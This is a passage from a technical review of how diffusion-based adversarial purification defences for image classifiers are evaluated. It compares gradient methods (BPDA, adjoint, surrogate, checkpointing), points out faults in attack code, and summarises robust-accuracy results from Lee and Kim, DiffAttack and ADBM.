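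The example also shows that a longer chain does not by itself make the gradient vanish. Over 100 denoising steps, the derivative shrinks by about 0.3% per step for s = 0.5 and about 4% per step for s = 0.05. Halving the step size would double the number of steps, but each would shrink the derivative half as much. The gradient is tiny for s = 0.05 because the purifier erases changes in that direction, which is useful for an attacker to know. A trained score network is less well behaved, and its derivatives could still grow or shrink for reasons less useful to an attacker. Kang and colleagues respond to this risk by adding losses at intermediate steps.

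For the deterministic sampler, the same calculation gives the square root of the factor above, or about 0.83 and 0.15, so this sampler erases less of a perturbation than the stochastic one. This is consistent with the gap of about five points between the two under later attacks.

### Replacing the purifier with the identity

BPDA with the identity function avoids the memory problem by ignoring the purifier on the backward pass. In the Gaussian example, it uses a derivative of 1 in both directions, although the true values are 0.68 and 0.02. The attack therefore uses part of its perturbation budget on changes that the purifier erases.

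An example with two neighbouring pixels shows how BPDA can weaken the attack. Here s is 0.5 along the direction that moves both pixels together and 0.05 along the direction that moves them apart, and the classifier's gradient at the purified image is 1 in the first direction and 3 in the second. BPDA uses this gradient unchanged. Because the second component is larger, the gradient is positive at one pixel and negative at the other, so PGD raises one and lowers the other. The purifier then removes 98% of the change. The exact gradient has components of 0.68 and 0.06. It is positive at both pixels, so PGD raises both, and 68% of the change survives purification. To first order, this step raises the loss about eleven times as much as the BPDA step.

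PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so BPDA works as well as the exact gradient when it gets all the signs right. Under an ℓ2 budget, an attacker usually follows the gradient itself, so the relative sizes matter too. For example, if an image has 100 directions of the first kind and 2,972 of the second, and the classifier is equally sensitive to all of them, a BPDA step has about a third of the effect of an exact step of the same length.

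Taking more steps does not correct this error, because BPDA is biased toward the same useless directions every time. A better approximation to the purifier would help, but Kang and colleagues note that it is hard to find a simple function that behaves like the whole sampling process.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues wanted gradients of the real purifier and turned to the adjoint method. Let f(x, t) be the factor that multiplies dt in DiffPure's reverse equation, and let a(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time t. This gradient obeys a second equation:

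da/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ a

The second equation needs the image x(t) at every time, which the defence has not stored. The method therefore solves both equations together from t = 0 to t*, starting with the purified image and the classifier's gradient. It reuses the random pushes from the original run with their signs reversed, so the image should retrace its path. At t*, a is the required gradient, apart from the factor √α. The method doesn't need to keep anything from earlier steps in memory, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues print the second equation without its minus sign, probably by mistake. In the Gaussian example, the printed version would make the gradient grow where it should shrink.

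The result is exact in continuous time. But a computer takes finite steps, and a backward step does not exactly undo a forward one, so the reconstructed images drift away from the ones the defence produced. Nie and colleagues state that the gradient closely matches its true value if the solver's numerical error is small.

That condition is hard for a purifier to meet. In the Gaussian example with s = 0.05, the denoising steps shrink any difference between two noisy values by a factor of about 45. Running the steps backwards magnifies differences by the same factor, so a small error near t = 0 becomes a much larger one at t*. An image has many directions in which errors grow like this. The drift does no harm in the Gaussian example because the derivative of the score is the same for every x. For a trained network, that derivative depends on the image, so the attack computes derivatives along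 a path that the defence never took.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim compare the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation on SODEF, a defence that has a differential equation inside the network and is small enough to run both. Under AutoAttack, SODEF's robust accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with backpropagation. SODEF is not a diffusion model, but the comparison shows that adjoint gradients can noticeably weaken an attack. The adjoint method also works only on purifiers defined by a differential equation, and many diffusion models instead use a fixed sequence of discrete steps.

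### The surrogate process

Lee and Kim proposed an alternative that relies on the same diffusion model being able to remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker replaces the 100-step run with, say, a 10-step run from the same t*, and backpropagates through it in the ordinary way. Because the forward and backward passes both use the short run, the gradient is exact, but for a slightly different purifier. The evaluator then tests the resulting image on the full defence.

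In the Gaussian example, ten steps of DiffPure's update rule give derivatives of about 0.66 and 0.007, compared with the true 0.68 and 0.02. The larger steps exaggerate how much the purifier erases in the narrow direction. But the attacker still learns which direction to use, and in the two-pixel case the surrogate gives the correct sign at both pixels.

Kassis and colleagues ran the same attack on DiffPure with surrogate and with exact gradients, taking the majority label over ten purifications. Robust accuracy was 43.75% with surrogate gradients and 39.45% with exact gradients. They call this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better. The difference is 11 images out of 256, which supports their view but is not unequivocal proof. The surrogate seems to be a good approximation that makes the attack slightly weaker.

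It still has to store a graph for every step of the short run. It needs less memory than ordinary backpropagation through the full defence, but more than a method that stores one graph at a time.

### Checkpointing

Checkpointing computes the exact gradient of the 100-step defence with little memory. It rests on the observation that the chain rule needs only one step's graph at a time. The procedure is as follows:

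1. Run the purifier without recording any graphs, and store only the images x_K, …, x_0.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient g_0 at the purified image.
3. Take the stored image x_1, run the last denoising step again with the graph switched on, and use the chain rule to get g_1 from g_0.
4. Delete the graph and repeat with x_2, x_3 and so on up to x_K.

In step 3, the derivative ∂D_k/∂x_k is a matrix with more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker never has to write it out. It is enough to compute the single number

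⟨D_k(x_k, z_k), g_{k−1}⟩

while treating g_{k−1} as a constant, and to differentiate that number with respect to x_k. The result is g_k.

Checkpointing keeps the memory used by the graphs constant, but the memory used by the stored images grows with the number of steps. Accounts usually describe the total as constant, and in practice the difference is negligible, since one hundred CIFAR-10 images in standard precision take up about 1.2 megabytes. The main drawback is extra computation, because the score network runs twice for every step. Kang and colleagues say they were the first to use the technique against diffusion-based purifiers, and they report using less than a tenth of the memory of the earlier approach they compared it with. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store the noise as well as the images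 and move the images to the computer's main memory.

The table compares the methods for a 100-step purifier, using the Gaussian example for the derivatives. The adjoint method looks perfect only because its drift does not appear in this example.

| Method | Derivative for s = 0.5 | Derivative for s = 0.05 | Score-network passes per gradient | Purifier graphs in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | 0.68 | 0.02 | 100 forward, 100 backward | 100 |
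| Identity BPDA | 1 | 1 | 100 forward | 0 |
| Adjoint method | 0.68 | 0.02 | 200 forward, 100 backward | 1 |
| Surrogate with 10 steps | 0.66 | 0.007 | 10 forward, 10 backward | 10 |
| Checkpointing | 0.68 | 0.02 | 200 forward, 100 backward | 1, plus 100 images |

Checkpointing requires as many network passes as the adjoint method but is more accurate, because it reads the stored original images instead of reconstructing them. The surrogate is faster than either, which may matter to an evaluator with limited computing time. Kassis and colleagues reply that attackers can prepare adversarial examples in advance, so a faster gradient gives them little practical advantage.

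### Averaging over random runs

An exact gradient holds for only one draw of the noise, so attackers combine it with EOT. Because the noise distribution does not depend on the image, the average gradient over N independent runs is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. If the gradient from one run has covariance Σ_g, the average has covariance Σ_g/N, so the typical error falls as 1/√N. Increasing N from 10 to 64 cuts this error by a factor of about 2.5, but increasing it from 64 to 128 cuts it only by a further factor of about 1.4.

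In the Gaussian example, every run has the same derivative because the noise is added to the result. Gradients differ between runs of a real purifier because the score network and the classifier are nonlinear, so their derivatives depend on where the noise has moved the image.

Kassis and colleagues measured the variation for one CIFAR-10 image purified with DiffPure. For each number of runs N, they computed 20 separate EOT gradients and measured their spread. The spread fell steeply at first and had mostly levelled off by N = 64. They recommend at least 64 runs when accuracy matters, but consider 10, a common choice in earlier work, workable when computing power is limited.

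A small N makes an attack less efficient but doesn't consistently push it in a wrong direction. PGD draws new noise at every step, so some of the error averages out over the attack. With N = 10, for example, a 100-step attack uses 1,000 purifications in total. Noise still weakens the attack when it flips the sign of the gradient at many pixels, especially if the attack has few steps in which to correct the error.

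Attackers also have to choose what to average across runs. Du and colleagues average the logits, the classifier's raw scores for each class, and then compute the loss. This gives every run equal weight. Attackers can also compute a loss for each run and average the losses. With the usual cross-entropy loss, runs in which the classifier is already wrong then influence the gradient most, and runs in which it is confidently right have very little influence.

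These gradients are slow to compute. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, Kassis and colleagues needed about 17 seconds to compute one CIFAR-10 gradient from a single run, including classification and backpropagation. Ten runs in parallel took about the same time, and 128 took 53 seconds, whereas 128 runs one after another would have taken about 41 times as long. Even in parallel, a 100-step attack with 128 runs per gradient can take almost an hour and a half per image. For 256 images that is up to 16 days on one card, although an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds will often finish sooner.

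### Faults in checkpointing code

Checkpointing is simple in principle but easy to implement incorrectly. Kassis and colleagues identified five faults in earlier attacks and wrote a gradient module, DiffGrad, to correct them. All five faults weaken the attack and so inflate the measured robust accuracy, by an amount that depends on the fault and the purifier.

The first fault is a rounding error. torchsde, a widely used library for stochastic differential equations, converts the time variable to its own number format. Checkpointing code that keeps time in a different format will call the score network at slightly different times when it recomputes the steps. On one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues found that the relative error in the gradient passed 90% by t* = 0.03 and reached 100% at t* = 0.1, DiffPure's usual setting. Errors this large would badly weaken an attack and inflate DiffPure's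 measured robustness. But they write only that earlier attacks "likely" used torchsde, so it is unclear which published figures the fault affected.

Another fault is to draw new noise during the recomputation instead of reproducing the original noise. In DiffPure, each step adds its noise after calling the score network, so the derivative of a step does not depend on the noise drawn in it. If the code has stored the image at every step, new noise changes almost nothing and the upward bias is negligible. New noise would matter more if the code stored only every tenth image, for example, because the recomputed images in between would differ from the originals. It also matters for purifiers that use random numbers inside more complicated calculations. Kassis and colleagues found a related effect in the graphics card's software, which can use different routines for the same calculation on different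 passes. This changed the gradient by less than 0.01%.

Using too few EOT samples also overstates robustness, for both DiffPure and other random purifiers. Earlier attacks often used 10 to 20 samples because standard attack software purified them one at a time. DiffGrad processes them in parallel.

The fourth fault affects only guided purifiers, which steer each denoising step towards the incoming image x_a. The image then influences the result at every step as well as at the start, and the full gradient is

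√α · g_K + Σ_k (∂D_k/∂x_a)ᵀ g_{k−1}

Basic checkpointing code leaves out the sum. The steering term is often a gradient too, and automatic differentiation treats such a term as a constant by default, which also makes g_K wrong. Kassis and colleagues measured a relative error of more than 10,000 with one guided purifier, so the incomplete gradient was thousands of times longer than the true one. An attack that uses the incomplete gradient can make a guided defence look much more robust than it is. The bias may be worst for purifiers that start from pure noise and use the incoming image only for guidance, because the image then affects the loss only through the missing terms. DiffPure is unaffected because it has no guidance.

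The last fault is a mismatch between the forward and backward passes of the surrogate process, which should use the same steps. Kassis and colleagues report that DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, ran the purifier forwards with small steps but computed derivatives for larger steps at the stored images. On one test image, with DiffHammer's own settings, the error was about as large as the correct gradient. This fault, too, makes a purifier look more robust than it is. It would change nothing in the Gaussian example, because the derivatives there do not depend on the image, so the error must come from how strongly the network's derivatives vary between nearby images.

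The large percentages make these measurements look more conclusive than they are. Each comes from a single image, and the relative error combines errors in length and direction. A gradient 10,000 times too long but pointing the right way would have a relative error of almost 10,000, yet PGD would take the same step because it uses only the signs. The 100% error from time rounding does not imply a gradient almost at right angles to the correct one, although Kassis and colleagues interpret it that way. A gradient of the correct length would give this figure if it were 60 degrees off, and one of almost zero length would give it in any direction. The share of pixels with the wrong gradient sign would be a better measure of the harm to an attack.

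To check DiffGrad itself, Kassis and colleagues compared every recomputed image with the one stored during the forward run, and the two matched exactly at every step. This test would catch wrong times, wrong noise and mismatched step sizes, but it cannot catch a missing guidance term, because leaving out a derivative does not change the images. They rely on their derivation of the formula for that term. A finite-difference test would cover it too, by fixing the noise, changing the input very slightly, and checking that the loss changes by the amount the gradient predicts.

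## The 2023 re-evaluation by Lee and Kim

DiffPure's original scores depended on adjoint gradients, and most older purifiers had been tested against nothing stronger than BPDA. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim tested whether these attacks were strong enough. They found that the adjoint method is not the best way to get gradients of the whole defence, that AutoAttack is no longer the best attack once better gradients are available, and that BPDA is no longer more effective than attacks that use such gradients. In their evaluation, DiffPure's robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 fell from the originally reported 70.64% to 46.84%.

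### The attacks and the budget for them

Lee and Kim attacked three purifiers that use score networks or diffusion models: DiffPure, the score-based ADP and the guided purifier GDMP. They also tested SODEF and DISCO, which do not use a diffusion model, to see whether the findings applied to other kinds of defence. The main tests used CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and, like the original DiffPure evaluation, a fixed random sample of 512 images.

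Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 purifications, so attacking one image required 4,000 purifications. They ran AutoAttack and BPDA for 100 steps with the same averaging. They report means over five runs.

ADP denoises in at most eight steps, which is few enough for ordinary backpropagation. DiffPure takes 100 steps, but a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold the computation graphs of only about 20. Lee and Kim therefore computed gradients for DiffPure using a surrogate process with 20 steps.

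### How much the adjoint method cost the attacker

DiffPure kept 74.38% robust accuracy under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Both methods approximate the gradient, so this comparison shows only that the surrogate is the better approximation.

In a smaller experiment in their appendix, Lee and Kim isolated the effect of gradient errors more cleanly. They ran the deterministic version of DiffPure in ten steps, which made exact backpropagation possible. Robust accuracy was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. The purifier and the attack were the same, so the difference of 34.5 points comes from errors in the adjoint gradients. Using a surrogate with only four steps to compute the gradients gave 36.41%, almost the same as with exact gradients.

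The adjoint method may not always perform this badly. Nie and colleagues measured 39.86% for their own deterministic sampler, presumably also with adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim's ten large steps probably made it harder to trace the denoising path backwards.

The gap between stochastic and deterministic denoising is 11 points here, compared with 31 points in the original evaluation, and part of that may come from the different number of steps.

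### Why AutoAttack did worse than plain PGD

AutoAttack is normally the harder test, and it was for adversarially trained classifiers in this study, but it was the easier test for purifiers. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. Its first row shows the classifier with the highest AutoAttack score under each budget.

| Defence | ℓ∞ 8/255, PGD | ℓ∞ 8/255, AutoAttack | ℓ2 0.5, PGD | ℓ2 0.5, AutoAttack |
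|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial training | 66.01% | 63.38% | 85.05% | 78.80% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% | 79.45% | 81.70% |
| ADP | 33.48% | 59.53% | 73.32% | 79.57% |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, DiffPure matches the best adversarial training against AutoAttack but is 19 points behind it against PGD.

Liu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way AutoAttack selects its output. Even the version for random defences accepts a perturbed image once a single run misclassifies it. If a perturbation fools DiffPure in 30% of purifications, one of these failures is almost certain to occur over many attack steps, and AutoAttack then accepts the image. The classifier still gets that image right on 70% of fresh runs. PGD instead keeps raising the average loss until the last step, even after the classifier has made a mistake.

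Clean images can cause a similar error. As Croce and colleagues had noted, AutoAttack by default returns an image unaltered if the classifier misclassifies it before the attack begins. DiffPure misclassifies about one clean image in ten, sometimes only because of the random noise drawn on that run. The classifier may then label the unaltered image correctly on the next run.

Liu and colleagues changed AutoAttack's code to evaluate candidates 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's score fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as the 55.96% they measured with PGD. So the attacks inside AutoAttack are not especially weak against purifiers, but the modified version took nearly 25 hours on one purifier, five times as long as PGD.

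Lee and Kim also gave AutoAttack half as many steps as PGD, which makes their comparison somewhat unfair. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because Liu and colleagues' PGD attack had only 20 steps and still beat the unrepaired AutoAttack.

### The smaller change under ℓ2

Better gradients hardly changed DiffPure's measured robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58% under AutoAttack, Lee and Kim measured 79.45% under PGD, and Liu and colleagues later measured 75.78% with exact gradients.

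The budget is large enough to matter, since the same attack reduced Liu and colleagues' classifier to 1.46% accuracy without a purifier. But a perturbation of length 0.5 is less than a third as long as a full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, and after the purifier removes part of it, too little may remain to change many labels.

### BPDA and the older purifiers

BPDA was the weakest of the three attacks on both ADP and DiffPure. ADP's robust accuracy was 66.91% under BPDA and 33.48% under PGD with direct gradients. DiffPure's was 81.45% under BPDA, 35 points higher than under PGD. GDMP's was 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under PGD.

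Lee and Kim's result for ADP is within a quarter of a percentage point of the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues reported. Lee and Kim used 200 attack steps and 20 purifications per gradient, while Croce and colleagues used ten steps and 200 purifications, so the figure does not seem to depend much on those settings.

DISCO, which uses a small network to predict a clean colour for every pixel, dropped from 47.18% to 0%. It is not a diffusion model and involves no long random process. Its evaluation under BPDA had not used the available gradients.

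BPDA also ranks purifiers unreliably. It puts GDMP almost nine points above ADP, but attacks with better gradients put GDMP more than nine points below.

Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for evaluating diffusion-based purifiers. They advise backpropagating through the full defence where memory allows, and otherwise using a surrogate process rather than the adjoint method. They present this as a more specific version of Croce and colleagues' advice. Checkpointing has since removed most of the memory problem.

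### Noise, steps and repeated purification

Lee and Kim next looked for settings that make a purifier more robust under the stronger attack. For most of these tests they denoised in only five steps, which kept the gradients exact.

Robust accuracy peaked at a noise level of about t* = 0.2, twice DiffPure's usual value, while clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Between t* = 0.1 and 0.2, robust accuracy rose from 44.77% to 50.43% with a stochastic sampler and from 37.15% to 51.29% with a deterministic one. Nie and colleagues had chosen DiffPure's t* using a weaker attack, which may have led them to use too little noise. However, they also denoised in many more steps, so the two optima are not directly comparable.

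More denoising steps made the defence stronger, especially with the stochastic sampler. Robustness still improved when Lee and Kim increased the steps in both the defence and the attacker's surrogate together, from one to 20, so the gain did not come only from the mismatch that grows when the defender alone uses more steps. Using exact gradients, Liu and colleagues found that the benefit levels off, with a similar purifier scoring 45.21% with 20 steps and 47.27% with 100.

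An attacker does not need to know which sampler the defender uses. At t* = 0.1, the stochastic defence had a robust accuracy of 46.68% against perturbations made with the deterministic sampler, only two points higher than when attack and defence used the same sampler.

Purifying an image several times in a row also raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding a second round changed robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00% and clean accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%. Against three rounds, an attack that simulated only two worked better than one that simulated all three. Simulating more rounds makes the gradient noisier, which can outweigh the benefit of matching the defense more closely.

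Averaging the classifier's output over many purifications mainly improved accuracy on clean images. At t* = 0.2, averaging over 40 runs raised clean accuracy by about eight points and left robust accuracy roughly unchanged.

### Purification in front of a robust classifier

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure and adversarial training work better together than either does alone. Lee and Kim placed a purifier in front of two adversarially trained networks, attacked the combination with PGD, and found that the networks were less robust with the purifier than without it.

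| Adversarially trained classifier | No purifier | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with TRADES, a standard method | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Trained with added generated images | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The better classifier lost 11 points at t* = 0.1 and 16 at t* = 0.2. This is likely because purification changes or blurs details that the classifier was trained to use, which lowers accuracy more than removing the perturbation raises it. The purifier here used only five denoising steps, so the full 100-step version might reduce accuracy less.

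Even so, 58.24% is higher than the 51.13% that DiffPure reached with an ordinary classifier of the same size. Adversarially training the classifier therefore seems to help a purifier, but the adversarially trained classifier does better without the purifier. In the original AutoAttack evaluation, which used adjoint gradients, the purifier appeared to contribute enough to hide this.

### A defence with gradually rising noise

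Lee and Kim used these experiments to design a new defence. It purifies each image in eight successive rounds, with little noise at first and more at the end. The first four rounds use 30 forward steps each, the next two use 50 and the last two use 125, on a scale where 100 steps correspond to DiffPure's t* = 0.1. Each round has as many denoising steps as forward steps, for a total of 470 denoising steps. The defence repeats this sequence ten times and combines the results, so one prediction takes 4,700 calls to the score network, 47 times as many as DiffPure.

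Lee and Kim give no theory for the schedule. They searched over settings and found that starting with less noise improved robust accuracy.

The table compares the new defence with DiffPure and with the best adversarially trained classifier of similar size in Lee and Kim's comparison. Where they ran both PGD and AutoAttack on a defence, the table shows the lower score, and "best" means the highest of these scores. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

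| Dataset and budget | DiffPure | New defence | Best adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 46.84% | 55.82% | 63.38% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 79.45% | 83.59% | 78.80% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 38.71% | 42.15% | 39.11% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 34.30% | 49.65% | 60.90% |

The new defence beats DiffPure in every setting, with about the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim acknowledge that it is still well behind adversarial training under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They say the same of CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, but they base that comparison on PGD scores, and PGD is the weaker attack on an adversarially trained classifier. When every defence is compared at its lowest score, the purifiers are more robust than the adversarially trained classifiers under ℓ2.

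The new defence's three-point lead on ImageNet is doubtful. To save time, Lee and Kim attacked the purifiers with only 20 PGD steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. When Liu and colleagues increased the attack on their own ImageNet purifier from 20 steps with ten purifications per gradient to 200 steps with 20 purifications, its robust accuracy fell from 46.92% to 35.31%. A drop a third of that size would erase the new defence's lead.

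The results for the new defence also show how misleading BPDA can be. The defence scored 88.40% under BPDA, less than two points below its clean accuracy, and 89.38% under Square Attack.

### What approximate gradients may have missed

All these figures are upper bounds, and the DiffPure figures come from an attack that approximates its 100-step process with a 20-step surrogate. Lee and Kim tested how much the quality of this approximation matters. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 62.93% with four surrogate steps, 50.12% with ten and 46.84% with 20. The attack was still getting stronger when memory ran out, so an exact gradient might have lowered the figure further.

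Later evidence suggests that the remaining loss was small for DiffPure. Liu and colleagues used checkpointing to compute exact gradients, with the same number of PGD steps and purifications as Lee and Kim. They measured 48.93% on 1,024 images, using a classifier they had trained themselves. The two-point difference from Lee and Kim's result means little because the classifier and images were different, but it gives no sign that exact gradients alone would have lowered that result by much.

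The uncertainty is greater for Lee and Kim's own defence. They tried six surrogates and reported the lowest robust accuracy. The strongest attack simulated three of the eight rounds, with seven denoising steps in place of 470. This surrogate was much cruder than the one they used against DiffPure, so part of the nine-point improvement on CIFAR-10 could reflect a weaker attack. However, a surrogate with four rounds and 20 steps was no more effective, leaving robust accuracy at 56.80%, so adding detail did not help within the range they could run.

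Computing time also limited the evaluation. Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment with 30 network calls per purification would take almost ten days on an NVIDIA A100. This makes longer attacks hard to run, and they can matter as much as better gradients. In Liu and colleagues' tests with exact gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 55.96% to 48.93% when they raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 200 and doubled the number of purifications per gradient.

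## Attacks with full gradients: DiffAttack, the ADBM evaluation and MEFA

Lee and Kim limited their surrogate to 20 steps because their graphics card didn't have enough memory for more. Three later attacks were designed to differentiate through all 100 of DiffPure's denoising steps by using checkpointing. The reported robust accuracies for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 are between 42% and 47%, so better gradients lowered Lee and Kim's 46.84% by only a few points. The results differ more for other purifiers and for the ℓ2 budget, partly because the groups used different criteria for a successful attack.

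### A loss along the whole denoising path

Kang and colleagues designed DiffAttack out of concern that gradients vanish or explode in such a long chain. An attacker normally computes the loss only at the classifier, thousands of layers away from the input image. They considered adding a classification loss at intermediate denoising steps, but an ordinary classifier gives poor gradients on the noisy images at those steps. Training a separate classifier for every noise level would take too much computation.

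DiffAttack instead compares images that the purifier already produces. On the way up to t*, the forward process passes through a noisy image x(t) at each time t. On the way back, the reverse process passes through x′(t) at the same times. The attack maximises

L = L_cls + λ · E_t[ d(x(t), x′(t)) ]

where L_cls is the usual classification loss, d is a distance between images, and the average runs over times spread evenly between 0 and t*. The second term pushes the denoised images away from the noised ones, so that the purifier fails to reconstruct the original. Near t*, x′(t) is only a few denoising steps from the input, so the gradient of a loss placed there has a short way to travel. Nie and colleagues had tried a similar objective on its own, comparing only the final purified image with the input, and it left DiffPure at 85%.

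A theorem links the new term to errors in the score network. Let q_t be the distribution of the attacked image after noising to time t, and q′_t the distribution of the partly denoised image at the same time. The total variation distance between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, satisfies

D_TV(q_t, q′_t) ≤ ½ √( E‖s − ∇ log q′_t‖² + C₁ ) + √( 2 − 2 exp(−C₂‖δ‖²) ) + ε_re

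The first term contains the network's squared score error on attacked images. C₁ collects constants, C₂ is 1/(8(1 − α(t))), and ε_re is the reconstruction error on clean images. Kang and colleagues conclude that driving the two distributions apart implicitly increases the score error.

That conclusion does not follow at the budgets they test. The middle term is about 1.41 for a full perturbation of 8/255 at t* = 0.1 and about 1.32 for an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 at t* = 0.075, and it grows at smaller t. Since a total variation distance cannot exceed 1, the inequality holds however small the score error is. The middle term measures how different a noised attacked image is from a noised clean one, and DiffPure's noise leaves them easy to tell apart. The extra loss is therefore a heuristic, and only experiments can show whether it helps.

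### What DiffAttack measured

Kang and colleagues built DiffAttack into the AutoAttack code and set it to 100 iterations, with 20 purifications per gradient. They ran one round with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss based on differences between class scores. Like plain PGD, the attack continues after the classifier makes a mistake.

DiffAttack's version of checkpointing, called segment-wise forwarding-backwarding, also works on discrete-step purifiers, where the adjoint method does not apply. For a batch of 16 images, ordinary backpropagation used 38.8 gigabytes of memory for 20 denoising steps and ran out at 30. DiffAttack used 2.8 gigabytes for 20 steps and 3.9 for 1,000.

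The table lists the main results. The earlier attack on DiffPure is Nie and colleagues' adjoint attack, and the earlier attack on the other purifier is BPDA. The other purifier uses a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), a diffusion model with discrete steps.

| Purifier | Dataset and budget | Classifier | Earlier attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
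| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29% | 45.31% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.58% | 64.06% |
| DDPM purifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 75.00% | 54.69% |
| DDPM purifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 76.56% | 67.97% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
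| DiffPure | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 31.25% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 43.18% | 32.81% |

Robust accuracy fell by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by more than 10 on ImageNet. The ℓ2 result stands out because Lee and Kim measured 79.45% with the same classifier, and Liu and colleagues measured 75.78% with exact gradients.

The figures also seem to come from few images. Kang and colleagues say they used 512 images and averaged over three random seeds, but all 15 of their DiffAttack results in the main comparisons are whole multiples of 1/128, which would be extremely unlikely for such averages. If they used 128 images, each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points.

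It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the new loss. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 54.69% with λ = 0.1, 46.88% with λ = 1 and 53.12% with λ = 10. The comparison leaves out λ = 0, which would show how much the classification loss alone lowers accuracy.

They also varied where along the path the loss applies, and found that spreading it evenly worked better than placing the same number of terms in only the first or the last third. They argue that a loss at small t has stable gradients, while one at large t has the gradient problem. This seems backwards for the reverse process, where the gradient of a loss at small t has to pass through almost the whole chain to reach the input.

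Another test varied the diffusion length, the number of noising steps. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, robust accuracy rose from 12.46% with 50 steps to 24.62% with 100 and 28.13% with 150, then fell to 26.83% with 200. Clean accuracy fell from 71.88% to 65.62% over the same range. Kang and colleagues attribute the weakness at short lengths to easier gradients, but the purifier also removes less of the perturbation when it adds less noise, and that alone may explain the weakness.

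### Plain PGD with exact gradients

*ADBM* mainly proposes a new purifier, but it begins by re-testing DiffPure without a special loss. The attack is PGD with exact gradients from checkpointing. It uses 20 purifications per gradient and 200 iterations, and is repeated three times on 512 images. Attacking one image takes 400,000 calls to the score network.

DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83%, with a spread of 1.27 points. The classifier was apparently a WideResNet-70-16, because the earlier results given for comparison are for that network (71.29% from Nie and colleagues and 51.13% from Lee and Kim).

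The earlier attacks are open to criticism because the adjoint and surrogate methods only approximate the gradient. A 2023 attack by Chen and colleagues computed exact gradients through checkpointing, but it used too few iterations or random runs and left DiffPure with 53.52% robust accuracy.

Doubling the attack's 20 purifications gave 45.64% and doubling its 200 iterations gave 46.16%, so increasing either one did not help. A different loss could still have done better, but DiffAttack's 45.31% with the same classifier does not suggest this.

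An attack can be weak even with exact gradients. Against a faster DiffPure with five deterministic denoising steps, AutoAttack with exact gradients left 62.70% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, while PGD left 42.2%. *ADBM* suggests that randomness disrupts how AutoAttack adjusts its step size. The fix by Liu and colleagues suggests that the problem is instead how AutoAttack selects its output.

The same attack also shows how little the length of the chain matters when denoising is deterministic.

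| Denoising steps | Robust, deterministic | Robust, stochastic | Clean, deterministic | Clean, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.41% | not tested | 91.80% | 17.58% |
| 5 | 42.16% | 31.25% | 92.38% | 68.75% |
| 10 | 41.02% | 41.02% | 92.18% | 84.77% |
| 100 | 41.21% | 45.83% | 93.50% | 90.49% |

Purification with one deterministic step is as robust as with 100. On an NVIDIA 3090 graphics card, that step and the classification take 0.06 seconds per image. The original DiffPure takes 4.42 seconds, and its robust accuracy is between four and five points higher.

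With five deterministic steps, robust accuracy rose steadily from 42.16% to 49.02% as the forward steps increased from 100 to 150. The test stopped below the level at which Lee and Kim's results had peaked, so this rise is consistent with the finding that a moderate length is best.

### A purifier trained on attacked images

DiffPure's score network was trained to denoise clean images, but as a defence it also receives attacked ones. *ADBM* (adversarial diffusion bridge model) addresses this mismatch by fine-tuning the same network. For each training image, a three-step PGD attack finds a perturbation that fools the classifier after denoising. The network then learns to remove both the noise and the perturbation, while the classifier stays unchanged. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

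The next table compares this purifier and DiffPure, each run with five deterministic steps, with the adversarially trained classifier that scored highest under the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all pixel changes to 12. The purifiers' results are under PGD, and the classifier's are under AutoAttack.

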